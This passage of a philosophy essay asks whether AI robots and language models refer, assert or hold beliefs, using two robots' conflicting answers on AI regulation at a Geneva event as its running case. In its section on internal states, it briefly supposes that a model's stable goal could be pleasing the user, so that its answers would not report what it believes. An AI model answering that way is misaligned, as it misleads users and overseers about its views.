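An account based on the designers' purposes handles such cases better. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* describes a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account and get messages from their bank addressed to "SAMUEL". Nobody at the bank was thinking of either man, but each message is about one of them in particular because he once filled in a form and the bank set up its system to use what he entered. Similarly, a thermostat can display a truth about the temperature because somebody designed it to. The designers of a language model meant it to produce true and relevant answers,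 so its sentences can be true or false. The essay relies partly on ChatGPT's own description of how it works, which is poor evidence. But it uses that description mainly to reject a rival view, on which models join the same chains of communication as human speakers, and the argument from design can be made without it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye direct another argument at a comparison between language models and photocopiers. They argue that if the people who wrote the training texts had used the same sentences with wildly different meanings, the model would have ended up with the same internal numbers and the same outputs, so what it produces does not depend on what the words mean. An externalist can accept all of this, because if meaning comes from the community, the same outputs would have had those other meanings in the imagined case.

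The externalists seem to have the better case for ordinary words. The word "regulation" in Ai-Da's answer means regulation, whatever produced it. Their view helps less with "limitations", because English allows several interpretations of Desdemona's line and something has to select one. The designers' purpose might settle which. If they built the robot to answer people's questions, the best interpretation is that the line answers "no" to the reporter's question, but if they built it to put on a show, the line may only be a motto.

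### What an assertion demands of its speaker

Suppose both answers meant something. Whether anyone asserted them depends on what assertion is, and philosophers have linked it to beliefs, rules and commitments.

On the simplest view, to assert something is to express a belief. Liars assert things they don't believe, so the usual requirement is only that the speaker be capable of believing or disbelieving what it says. Whether a language model can have beliefs is a separate question. Bernard Williams wrote in 1973 that a machine's "assertions" need scare quotes, because asserting involves deciding whether to say what one believes. Paul Grice's classic 1957 analysis requires the speaker to have three intentions: that the hearer form a belief, that the hearer recognise this intention, and that this recognition be part of why the hearer forms the belief. To meet this standard, the robot Desdemona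 would have needed intentions about what the reporter thought it intended. That may be too much to require of people as well. Williams and Bayne note that children under three arguably can't think about other minds in this way, and that adults often converse by cruder means.

Other philosophers define assertion by a rule, such as "say only what you know", though rival versions require belief, good evidence or truth instead. Breaking the rule doesn't stop a remark from being an assertion, just as a foul doesn't stop a match from being football. So whether a robot's sentence is an assertion depends on whether the rule applies to the robot, not on whether the robot knows what it is talking about.

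Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, whose argument Williams and Bayne set out, think that the norm governing assertion applies only to speakers whom others can penalise for breaking it. For a penalty to be possible, listeners have to keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker has to be sensitive to this, and losing credibility has to be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn accept that listeners can track how reliable a chatbot is, and that training on people's ratings may make some chatbots sensitive to it. But they see little reason to think that a chatbot is conscious or cares about anything, and so little reason to think that losing credibility could be bad for it. They compare it to a thermometer with a complaints button that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints, but isn't punished by them.

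On commitment accounts, someone who asserts that AI needs regulation is expected to give reasons if challenged, to avoid contradicting herself a moment later, and to retract the claim if it proves unsupported. A robot that runs on a language model can do something like each of these within one conversation. It can answer "Why?" with reasons, and Sophia's second answer about robot leaders looked somewhat like a retraction. But a reporter who wanted to hold Desdemona to its statement a week later would in practice have had to write to its maker, and if Ai-Da's answer had turned out to be badly wrong, Aidan Meller would have been the one embarrassed. It is therefore doubtful that the robots can be held to account for what they say.

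### No assertion, or something close to it

Reto Gubelmann (2024) concludes that language models perform no speech acts, because they lack intentions and have no interests of their own. The qualification "For Now" in his paper's title matters because his argument and Butlin and Viebahn's both concern the chatbots of a few years ago.

Williams and Bayne find flat denials of this kind unsatisfying because they don't explain why chatbots seem to make assertions. Developers tune chatbots to be informative, and people use them because they often are. Users complain that a chatbot "hallucinates" when it presents a falsehood as fact, but not when they have asked it for a story, which suggests that they think it is doing something different in each case. Unlike talking clocks, chatbots also defend, explain and withdraw what they have said.

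They themselves consider chatbots borderline cases, or "proto-asserters". They compare chatbots to toddlers, while stressing that the two are very different in other respects. A toddler may say "zoo!" when asked what she did today. She has a partial grasp of the word, little sense of what her listener knows and no reputation to lose, but she can learn from being told "that's not a dinosaur, that's a rhinoceros". It would be odd to insist that she asserts nothing until a particular birthday. In their view, chatbots also have some features of assertion to some degree. The thermometer with the complaints button has too few, because it can't explain or defend its readings and doesn't switch between stating, asking and pretending.

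Mitchell Green and Jan Michel (2022) doubt that anything can be partly a speech act, since a person has either made a promise or a bet or has not. The toddler example is a good reply about understanding, which clearly comes in degrees, but it is less convincing about commitment. Adults don't yet hold a small child to her word but expect to do so later, whereas nobody expects this of Desdemona.

### Make-believe

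Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, attributes the appearance of assertion to what the audience imagines. He accepts that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless, but thinks they are meaningful within the user's game of make-believe. When an actor playing Brutus draws a banana, the audience is supposed to imagine a dagger, and it doesn't matter what the farmer who grew the banana had in mind. Text on a screen can be a prop in the same way, and the user imagines that a character wrote it.

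Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a 1960s program that played a psychotherapist called DOCTOR, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. Its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled when his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she used it. He took this as a sign of delusion. Mallory points out that if she had really believed DOCTOR was a person, she might have worried about switching the computer off at night. More likely, she was absorbed in a fiction, like a theatregoer who cries at a character's death, and didn't want a colleague watching.

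People can learn from such games. "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is literally false on this view, but the listener still learns when the film is on. Mallory treats pocket calculators the same way. A user "asks" for a sum and "trusts" the answer, and this works because the calculator's outputs reliably match the correct answers.

Williams and Bayne object that Mallory's view puts chatbots on the same level as calculators. Mallory accepts this and says that better chatbots are more convincing props, but it is hard to believe that this is the only difference. He also grants that some people are wrong about what they are talking to, such as someone who argues with a bot on Twitter, thinking it is human.

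The account suits the Geneva event unusually well, whatever its merits for ChatGPT, because one robot appeared as a rock singer and another as a painter, on a stage in front of an audience. But someone who read their lines in a news report the next day, without seeing the show, may not have been playing a game at all.

### The maker as the speaker

Perhaps someone other than the robots asserted the lines. Philip Nickel (2013) compares artificial speech to what an eight-year-old girl says when her father sends her to buy flour. She says the words, but he is responsible for them. In the same way, a robot could speak for its maker.

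Ordinary chatbots are hard to treat as proxies that speak for someone else. Williams and Bayne, following Ori Freiman, object that an algorithm generates each answer without direct human involvement, so there is usually no one whose assertion it could be. Proxy speech is more plausible when an organisation has endorsed a machine's outputs in advance. In Green and Michel's example, a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines, and the police are speaking to the driver through the system.

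Butlin and Viebahn raise a dilemma for the proxy account. Someone who reads out another person's script only passes on that person's words. But a spokesman who chooses his own words is making assertions himself, about what his employer thinks, and he needs the same abilities as any other speaker. A robot that composes its answers on the spot looks more like the spokesman. So the proxy account either leaves out what distinguishes the robot from a recording, or brings back every difficulty about the robot's beliefs and intentions.

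The robots in Geneva were better candidates for proxy speech than most chatbots, because they were there partly to represent their makers' work. But Sophia's maker objected to its claim about robot leaders, so any endorsement he had given in advance didn't cover that claim. There is no record of either maker adopting his robot's answer on regulation as his own.

### The airport announcement

Freiman and Boaz Miller ask why an airport loudspeaker announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. Passengers hear the same words and learn the same thing either way. Freiman and Miller call machine outputs "quasi-testimony", or "quasi-assertion", when people have designed them to resemble testimony and they meet a similar standard of reliability.

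Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, gives the best case for this view before rejecting it. A defender can grant that computers have no beliefs and make no decisions, but reply that this makes no difference to how knowledge gets from speaker to hearer, because what matters is that a reliable internal state caused the sentence. If so, anyone who refuses to call the announcement an assertion is disagreeing only about the word.

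Almotahari's own view is that people pass on knowledge in a special way, by cooperating. A cooperative speaker has what he calls discursive respect, meaning she is disposed to take her listener's goal properly into account when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. Such respect calls for respect in return, because anyone who benefits from it and gives none back is mooching. He argues that we owe language models no such respect. He concludes that they have none for us, are not cooperative speakers, and cannot make assertions.

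The argument can also be reversed. A chatbot trained to be helpful adjusts its answers to what the user wants to know. Someone who thinks this is enough for discursive respect could conclude that we owe chatbots some in return. To block that conclusion, Almotahari has to argue that chatbots fall outside his definition because they don't deliberate about what to say. Whether they deliberate is part of the old dispute about what goes on inside the machine.

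The airport example shows that an organisation can speak through a machine, but not that the machine speaks for itself. A passenger who misses her flight because of a wrong announcement complains to the airport or the airline, whether an employee or a computer made it. The example also depends on there being a fact to pass on, such as a gate number. Desdemona's "I don't believe in limitations" gave reporters no comparable fact, except perhaps about what Desdemona believed, and whether it believed anything is in dispute.

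### "It is raining, but I don't believe it"

Experimenters can look for one odd effect of assertion. "It is raining, but I don't believe it" could easily be true, since it often rains without my believing it, but I can't sensibly say it. This puzzle is known as Moore's paradox, after the philosopher G. E. Moore. The usual explanation is that by asserting that it is raining I present myself as believing it, and then I deny that I do. The absurdity disappears if I am only reading the words off a page.

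*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the first test of Moore's paradox on language models. It used 12 models, eleven from the Qwen, K2-Horizon and Gemma families and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each of 200 propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", was given three endings: "but I don't believe that" (Moore's sentence), "but that's okay" (harmless) and "but it isn't" (a contradiction). The models had to judge whether a character called Robin made sense when she sincerely said each sentence. Overall, they accepted the harmless sentences most often, Moore's sentences less often and the contradictions least often, which is how people rank them. Rewording Moore's sentences did not generally make them more acceptable to the models.

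The researchers then put the same sentence in a different situation. A teacher asks Robin to read aloud the line on her worksheet, "The side gate is closed", and to add her own comment. The table shows how many percentage points this change added to the share of "yes, it makes sense" answers, with and without the models writing out their reasoning first.

| What Robin says | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
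|---|---|---|
| "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" | +53 | +40 |
| The worksheet line followed by "but that's okay" | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" (not on the worksheet) | −4 | +10 |

The classroom setting made little difference for the other two sentences, so the large effect is mostly due to Robin reading the line instead of asserting it. The models evidently respond to the difference between reading a sentence and asserting it.

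They may not do so by thinking about Robin, however. A listener who reasons about speakers works out which situations would lead someone to say such a thing. In the theory that Zheng and colleagues used, this comes to

$$L(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\,S(u \mid s)$$

where $S(u \mid s)$ is the probability that a speaker in situation $s$ would say $u$, $P(s)$ is how likely the situation was beforehand, and $L(s \mid u)$ is how likely the listener should think it after hearing $u$. If a speaker in some situation would never say $u$, then $S$ is zero, so $L$ must be zero too, however common the situation is.

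The models often broke this rule. In one situation, Robin has checked that something is true, but a feeling makes her believe the opposite, like a visitor who knows that a glass walkway has passed inspection and still expects it to give way. Most of the models judged that Robin would not utter Moore's sentence there, but would assert what she believed. Yet when asked which situations the sentence might have come from, they included this one. The average rate of such errors ranged from 2 to 34 per cent across the model families without written reasoning, and from 27 to 58 per cent with it.

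The models' written reasoning suggests an explanation. In 70 per cent of the reasoning texts they wrote without context for the sentence, the models rejected it by citing a rule, either naming Moore's paradox or stating that sincere assertion implies belief. They did not work out in any of the texts what Robin could assert given her evidence and beliefs. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers. They warn that such texts may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Another language model sorted the texts into types, which is a further reason for caution.

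The experiment leaves open whether language models make assertions, because it tests them as judges of speech. Even when the models rated what a speaker would say, the speaker was Robin. A model could explain perfectly what is wrong with Moore's sentence without ever asserting anything, and a child who can't explain it can still assert that it is raining. Evidence about whether models make assertions would have to come from their own statements. A chatbot that says it is raining and then, when asked, says that as an AI it has no beliefs has produced both halves of Moore's sentence. If its user finds nothing absurd in this, she may not have taken "it is raining" as an assertion in the full sense, or she may have dismissed the disclaimer as a formality.

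### What this means for the two robots

Suppose that language models wrote both answers on regulation, and that listeners would naturally hear Desdemona's line as a "no". If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, only the meanings that listeners supplied conflicted, and AFP's word "split" describes the audience's interpretation. If the words did have meanings but Gubelmann is right about speech acts, the two sentences conflicted, but nobody asserted either of them.

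For Williams and Bayne, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether the robots disagreed in what they claimed. If two toddlers look at the same picture and one says "dino!" and the other "rhino!", most people would call this a disagreement of sorts, without expecting either child to defend her position. On Mallory's account, the singer and the painter disagreed the way two characters in a play do. A reporter can write that they disagreed, as a theatre critic would, as long as readers know it was a show.

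If robots only quasi-assert, they are more like two departure boards that show different gates for one flight. The boards conflict, and a traveller has good reason to find out which is wrong, but nobody would ask the boards to settle it between themselves. The traveller can check by walking to a gate, but a conflict about regulation can't be checked that way.

Of these answers, only proxy speech identifies a person whom a reporter could ask about the robot's claim. If both makers stood by what their robots said, the disagreement was an ordinary one between two people or two companies. Meller complained to AFP about the slowness of regulation, but it is not clear that he was endorsing what Ai-Da had called for.

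Even if neither robot asserted anything, they might still be in a state of disagreement, which takes beliefs or attitudes but no speech.

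## Whether a language model can hold a belief

Someone who says that her phone thinks it is in the car park is not claiming much. A reporter who writes that two robots disagree about regulation, and means it literally, is claiming that each has a belief or an attitude that conflicts with the other's. If a person wrote the robots' lines, that person's beliefs are the ones to ask about. So suppose that a language model composed Ai-Da's answer, and consider the report "this robot believes that AI should be regulated". Whether it could be true depends on what a belief is. Philosophers have identified beliefs with patterns in behaviour, with dispositions and with internal states, and these theories can give different results for the same robot. (A belief might also belong to something other than the robot, such as the model, but that matters only if there is a belief at all.)

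### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Interpretationism is the view that a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it, as part of a rational pattern, predicts its behavior well enough. Its best-known defender, Daniel Dennett, started from a method of prediction he called the intentional stance. Someone who wants to predict a chess computer's next move can ignore its circuits, assume that it knows the position and wants to win, and ask what a sensible player would do. Dennett counts a system as a believer if this method works reliably for it over a wide range of situations.

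We have to learn something from the method that we didn't already know. Dennett joked that one could treat a lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but anyone could have predicted that without mentioning its desires.

In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett explained why such attributions can be more than convenient fictions. A pattern in some data is real, he argued, if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list, even when the description has to include exceptions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone asks a robot about regulation in 1,000 different ways and records whether each answer is for or against. The complete list takes 1,000 bits, one per answer. If 900 answers were in favour, a description of the form "in favour, except in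 these cases" takes about

$$1000\times\bigl(-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1\bigr)\approx 469$$

bits, which is less than half. If the answers split 500 to 500 with no further order in them, no description is shorter than the list, and "it favours regulation" corresponds to no pattern.

A system holds a belief only if the belief shows in many kinds of its behaviour at once. A doll that says "Regulate AI!" whenever a child squeezes it is consistent, but nobody thinks the doll has a view. Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together. On this view, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to promote them.

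In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply interpretationism to language models and stress that it requires neither consciousness nor a separate internal state for each belief. They focus on cases where a model invents a name for something new. A photocopier can only pass on names that people have already used, so comparing models to photocopiers does not explain these cases. If the model has beliefs and intentions, it can name things in the ordinary way.

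Critics of interpretationism worry that a machine could behave like a believer for the wrong reasons. Ned Block imagined one that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up every remark in a table of stored replies. It seems to believe nothing, although its behaviour fits a rational pattern. An interpretationist can answer that there are far too many possible conversations to store in a table, and that any machine we could actually build to converse so well would need some inner organisation. Language models are not tables of this kind. According to *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), they memorise some passages word for word but also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data.

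Some philosophers think everyday practice already justifies attributing beliefs to language models. Millière and Buckner summarise a recent argument by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who point out that people reliably recognise when somebody has answered a question, and that people say chatbots answer questions too. Cappelen and Dever argue that only something with beliefs and intentions can answer a question, so a reason to say that a chatbot answered is also a reason to say that it has beliefs. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) proposes more modestly that everyday practice gives us some reason to attribute undemanding states such as beliefs, though other evidence can override it, and that we should be much more cautious about consciousness. The modest version is easier to accept, because people also say that a search engine answered their question, and few would infer that it has beliefs.

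For an interpretationist, the robot believes that AI should be regulated if attributing that belief to it helps predict what else it will say and do. For example, it should object when someone proposes scrapping a safety law, and prefer an audited supplier to an unaudited one. Ai-Da's answer fits this pattern, but a robot ready to argue the opposite a minute later could have given the same answer.

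### Quasi-belief

Many people want to use this method without committing themselves to the theory. A programmer may need to know whether a model "thinks" it is writing for Linux or for Windows, because this affects the commands it will produce, and a debate about the nature of belief would only hold her up. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, offers the term "quasi-belief" for such purposes. A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour is interpretable as that of a system that believes it. An interpretationist would give the same definition for belief itself. Chalmers only stipulates it as the meaning of a new word, and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. (He attributes them to an entity tied to a single conversation.)

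The term "quasi-belief" may be too broad. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that one could say ELIZA, the 1960s therapist program, quasi-desired to know more about its users. To him, the difference between ELIZA and a language model does not feel like a matter of degree, and he thinks philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. But ELIZA is a poor example of interpretable behaviour. A curious listener notices nonsense, whereas ELIZA would usually turn it into another question, so attributing curiosity to ELIZA predicts little beyond its next line.

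A more serious complaint is that "quasi" obscures how uneven these systems are. It suggests a state that resembles belief in every setting, only more weakly. A language model might instead match a human believer closely in one setting and fail bizarrely in another. It might argue with apparent conviction for strict rules on facial recognition and then, in the next task, write a program that breaks those rules without mentioning the conflict. Someone who had heard that the model quasi-believes in regulation would not expect this. The critics would rather describe what the model does in each setting than use one word that leads people to extrapolate between settings.

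Chalmers answers a version of this complaint by saying that interpretation needs only a core of consistency. A system can have many quasi-beliefs on subjects where its behaviour is consistent, and none where it is not. This is a good reply to someone who denies that models have any quasi-beliefs, but it doesn't help anyone find out which subjects those are, and a disputed policy question could easily not be one of them. There is also a risk that readers will take "quasi-belief" to mean "not a real belief", when the definition leaves that question open.

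So a reporter could avoid the dispute over real belief by writing that Ai-Da quasi-believes that AI should be regulated. The reporter would still need the same evidence about the robot's behaviour that an interpretationist would need.

### Belief as a set of dispositions

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, compares beliefs to personality traits. Extraverts tend to act, think and feel in certain ways. Something in their brains produces these tendencies, but being an extravert consists in having them. Similarly, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed, other things being equal, to say so if asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted at the sight of them, and to think less of a friend's taste for wearing them. Someone with this belief might still keep quiet to spare the friend's feelings. An alien with nothing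 like a human brain would have the same belief if it had the same dispositions.

Schwitzgebel's view differs from interpretationism mainly because it includes conscious experiences, such as revulsion, surprise, doubt and inner speech, among the things a believer is disposed to have. If he is right, a robot that experiences nothing is at best a borderline believer, however much it behaves like a believer. We would have to know whether the robot is conscious before we could say whether it fully believes anything about regulation, and Schwitzgebel expects experts to disagree about machine consciousness for a long time.

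People will want to talk about what robots think in the meantime, so he introduces "belief*", which requires only the right dispositions to behave and reason. He lists conditions under which a language model has a belief*. Applied to regulation, they come to this:

- Asked directly, it consistently says that AI should be regulated, or something to that effect.
- It frequently says so when the point is relevant to something else, for example whether a hospital should buy an untested diagnostic system.
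- It rarely denies the view or claims to have none.
- It commonly draws the obvious conclusions, such as that somebody has to enforce the rules.
- All of this is fairly stable unless it receives new evidence.

When Schwitzgebel wrote in early 2025, models often failed such conditions. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs, sometimes preferred eggs to waffles, and sometimes declined to choose. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, then counted the places and reached cobalt in the same reply. But he found models very stable on common knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France, and thought this stability was probably enough for belief*.

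Models' mistakes about the periodic table quickly become out of date as the models improve. Regulation is closer to the waffles example than to the Paris one, because the texts a model learns from contain all sorts of opinions about it. A chatbot that argues for regulation when pressed, but otherwise says that as an AI it has no opinions, also has trouble meeting the condition about claiming to have no view.

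Dispositionalism can seem unable to account for how beliefs explain actions. The philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko argues that people ordinarily think of a belief as a stored inner cause. If a belief in regulation is partly a disposition to speak in favour of regulation, then "it said so because it believes it" looks like an empty explanation. Schwitzgebel replies that a glass can break because it was fragile, even though fragility is just a disposition to break. This explanation is informative because it suggests that the glass would have broken under many other light knocks too. Similarly, saying that Ai-Da called for regulation because it believes* in regulation means that its answer did not depend on how the AFP reporter phrased the question.

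On Schwitzgebel's own account, if Ai-Da has no experiences, it is at best half true that the robot believes AI should be regulated. It could be entirely true that the robot believes* this, but the press conference was a test of only the condition about a direct question, and only a single test.

### Belief as an internal state

Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske think a belief is an internal state that represents something about the world and plays the right role in reasoning and action. On this view, two robots could give the same answers in every interview while only one of them believed what it said.

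Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal states that represent things. In one of their main examples, researchers trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. From the model's internal states, they could tell whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Other researchers altered such states and found that the model's next moves changed to fit the altered board.

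However, a representation need not be a belief. A novelist can represent a murder in detail without believing that it happened. Millière and Buckner set out four criteria that Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed for deciding when an internal state is belief-like. The last column of the table shows how they apply to regulation.

| Criterion | What it requires | For "AI should be regulated" |
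|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state tracks the truth | There is no agreed truth to compare it with |
| Coherence | The state respects logic and meaning | It should not also mark "No AI should be regulated" as true |
| Uniformity | One way of reading the state works across subjects | A method that works for capital cities should work for policy |
| Use | The model relies on the state to produce its output | Altering the state should alter what the model says |

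The accuracy criterion is difficult to apply to opinions. Researchers could look for a state that marks true sentences in geography and chemistry, and then check whether it also marks the sentence about regulation. But this test would depend almost entirely on uniformity, meaning that the state marks truth in the same way across different kinds of sentences, and existing methods do badly on that criterion. Some methods that seemed to detect whether a model treats a sentence as true did worse than chance on the negations of the same sentences.

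It is also unclear whether a model's representations guide its actions as beliefs do. One doubt is that a model only produces text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that Google's PaLM-E system already connects a language model to a robotic limb and can pick up a bag of crisps on request. They add that a human whose whole life took place in text could still have beliefs and desires.

Goldstein and Levinstein look for evidence of planning in games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Mei and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT-3 tended to make higher offers if it had played the responder before. ChatGPT-4's offers did not change, but it asked for less as responder if it had been the proposer before. Goldstein and Levinstein think this behaviour suggests that the models can use game theory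 to deal with other agents. But it might simply be an effect of having the earlier game in the text, and they conclude that the data are not decisive.

They think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. A small change in a prompt's wording can change what a model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing any goal. Perhaps each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs. Or perhaps the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its answers vary because it does not say what it believes. In that case, the model could still have beliefs, but its answers would be useless as a guide to them. If Ai-Da's stable goal was to please the audience at a UN summit, its call for regulation would be evidence of what such audiences like to hear, not of what Ai-Da believed.

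Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for matching a model's internal states to beliefs and desires are too fragile, and that researchers should start from behaviour. They have a point, because researchers need behaviour to identify which internal states might be beliefs. But behaviour in an interview may not distinguish a sincere answer from an obliging one. Internal evidence might, and Goldstein and Levinstein note that researchers have complete access to the inside of a language model, which nobody has to a human brain. They expect this access to make it easier for representationalists than for interpretationists to settle whether a model has beliefs.

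A representationalist could therefore say that the report about Ai-Da may be true, and that no reporter in the room could have found out.

### Degrees of confidence

Beliefs can be more or less confident. By one of MacFarlane's tests, a small difference in confidence is enough for a disagreement, so two robots might disagree about whether regulation would work even if neither denies that it would. Researchers often publish figures for how confident a language model is. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, make three claims about these figures, covering their meaning, their subject and their reliability.

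They claim that researchers generally mean the figures literally, as degrees of belief. Researchers attribute confidence in claims about the world, such as that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, so the figures can't just be shorthand for token probabilities. Many researchers also say they want honest systems, and they distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a well-calibrated person, whose 80 per cent predictions come true 80 per cent of the time. This suggests they want more than useful numbers.

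Keeling and Street say it is plausible but unproven that language models have degrees of belief. Some models can navigate a simulated environment using text commands and then describe it, possibly because they have internal states corresponding to degrees of confidence about where things are. But learned statistical patterns might also explain this ability. Models contain information about which sentences are true, but this doesn't show that they hold beliefs. If a model had desires that happened to be strongest for true propositions, its internal states would contain the same information.

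Finally, Keeling and Street claim that even if models have degrees of belief, the usual ways of measuring them may not work. A researcher can ask the model how confident it is, but its answer is a random draw from several possible answers. She can ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears, but the counts depend on settings unrelated to the model's beliefs. At a lower temperature, for instance, the model would repeat its most likely answer more often and so seem more confident. They suggest that the temperature used in training, usually 1, might be the right one, but add that nobody has yet explained why the spread of answers should reflect confidence even then.

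She can also read the probabilities directly, but they belong to tokens, and a belief is about a proposition. "Yes", "Certainly" and "I think so" are different strings that all endorse regulation. One could add them up:

$$P(\text{endorse})=\sum_{a\in A}P(a)$$

where $A$ is the set of all complete answers that amount to a yes. The total is the probability that the model will endorse regulation when asked. It takes a further argument to show that this is also how strongly the model believes in regulation. A civil servant may be certain that a law is needed and still say so only half the time.

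### From a bare model to a robot

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022), an AI researcher at Imperial College London, starts from the ordinary use of the word "belief". He first considers what he calls the bare-bones model, a language model with nothing built around it. Given "The country to the south of Rwanda is", this model will assign a high probability to "Burundi". Shanahan argues that knowing which word is likely to come next is not the same as knowing where Burundi is. The model also assigns a high probability to "little" after "Twinkle, twinkle", and it makes no sense to say that it knows that twinkle twinkle little. A bare model may contain knowledge, but only in the sense that an encyclopedia does.

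A chatbot is a larger system that takes turns in a conversation, so one can at least sensibly ask whether it has beliefs. Shanahan still answers no for a simple chatbot, because he thinks a belief about our world requires the ability to update beliefs in the light of evidence from that world, and a simple chatbot has only the conversation. Bob, who tells Alice that Burundi is south of Rwanda, can look at a map, ask someone or argue the matter out, and can change his mind as a result.

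The philosopher Grace Helton defends a related requirement, that a believer must be able to change a belief when given strong evidence against it. A model might seem to fail this requirement because its internal numbers usually stay fixed after training. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the model can still adapt to evidence within a conversation, even though it won't remember what it learned in the next one. This answers Helton, since people forget things too, but Shanahan could say that reading evidence typed in by a user is not the same as observing the world directly.

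Training on people's ratings makes little difference to his argument. His example is a controversial politician named Boris Frump. The original model might complete "Boris Frump is a" with a compliment or an obscenity, while a model whose raters preferred neutrality might produce "well-known politician". He says that asking the trained model a question is roughly asking which likely words its raters and users would most approve of. If so, a chatbot's answer on whether AI should be regulated may depend heavily on what its developer told the raters to reward.

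Shanahan thinks the word "belief" fits better as the system gains more abilities. A system that consults websites can be corrected by something outside the conversation. The word fits better still when the system has vision, although one that learned from captioned pictures may write "dog" because it detected a kennel. His example of a system with a body is SayCan, a robot that can handle a spilt drink. A language model suggests useful steps, such as finding a sponge, while another program uses the sensors to judge which steps are possible. If the robot offers to fetch a cup and then does so, a user might say it knew the cup was there. An engineer might hesitate to say that it really understood the situation, because it can do only a few simple things and learned its language from text alone.

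One objection is that Shanahan confuses how engineers train a model with everything it can do. Millière and Buckner call this mistake the redescription fallacy. A model trained to predict the next word may have developed other abilities because they help with prediction, as the Othello model did when it learned to represent the board.

Shanahan (2024) replied to such readings in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*. When he writes that language models don't literally have beliefs, he means that the word "belief" is not always appropriate for them when it would be for a person who said the same thing. He had not meant that a model is just a predictor and therefore cannot have beliefs, and he wished he had phrased some sentences more carefully. He suggests that the word's original use is in situations where someone wonders whether a pot is full of water, goes to look, and then speaks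 and acts differently, but a simple chatbot can't go and look at the pot.

This clarification removes the conflict with the Othello result, but it also weakens the conclusion. Words can come to be used outside their original setting, and Schwitzgebel expects this to happen to "belief" once people live with useful robots. For now, under Shanahan's advice, a journalist could write casually that Ai-Da thinks AI should be regulated. Insisting that the robot really believes it would be misleading unless the robot can find things out and change what it says and does accordingly.

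### When the body has nothing to do with the subject

Having bodies does not by itself show that the Geneva robots had a better claim to beliefs than an ordinary chatbot. Schwitzgebel describes a case in which a body does make a difference. A nursing robot rolls to the drawer where it left a patient's pills the day before, but somebody has moved them. The natural explanation is that the robot thought the pills were still there, especially if it then asks who moved them and starts to search. Its movements and its words depend on the same information, and its sensors can show that the information is out of date.

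Regulation differs from the pills example in two ways. As far as anyone knows, Ai-Da would paint the same portraits and Desdemona would sing the same songs if their answers in Geneva had been reversed. And a camera can show that a drawer is empty, but not whether a law would prevent more harm than it caused. So the same robot could have beliefs* about drawers but none about regulation, even though it produces sentences about both.

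A belief need not lead to action. One of Schwitzgebel's examples is the belief that Confucius loved the rituals of the early Zhou dynasty, which makes little difference to most people's behaviour. But a person who favours regulation usually has other dispositions too. She may feel annoyed by the opposite view, vote for a candidate because of her own view, or notice that it commits her to paying for inspectors. To hold the same view, a robot would need some equivalent of these dispositions, which a body alone doesn't provide.

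Software without a body might come closer to holding a belief than Ai-Da. A program could vet a company's purchases, argue that AI needs regulation, and refuse to approve an unlicensed system even when no instruction told it to. Its actions would then fit its words about regulation, which no one has shown for Ai-Da. On the related question of whether a language model can represent the world outside language, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient. They argue that it depends on whether the model's training selected internal states for getting the facts right.

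### Understanding that one could be wrong

Shanahan notes that Donald Davidson used a similar argument to question whether there can be belief without language. Davidson set it out in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982). Like Dennett, he was an interpretationist, but he set much stricter conditions for belief, including the capacity to disagree.

Davidson holds that nobody can have a belief without understanding that beliefs can be mistaken. He gives the example of a man who believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. If the man is surprised, he is aware that what he believed differs from what he found. To be aware of this, he needs the concept of a belief as something that may or may not match the facts.

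Davidson then asks how anyone could acquire that concept. A solitary creature's reactions to its surroundings may change, but this doesn't give it the idea that it was wrong before. Two creatures that react to the same object and to each other are in a different position, which Davidson compares to triangulation. A person fixed to one spot can tell an object's direction but not its distance, and needs a bearing from a second point to work that out. For the idea of an objective world, he thinks, the second point has to be another creature, connected to the first by language. When two speakers describe the same object differently, each has a reason to think that one of them is wrong.

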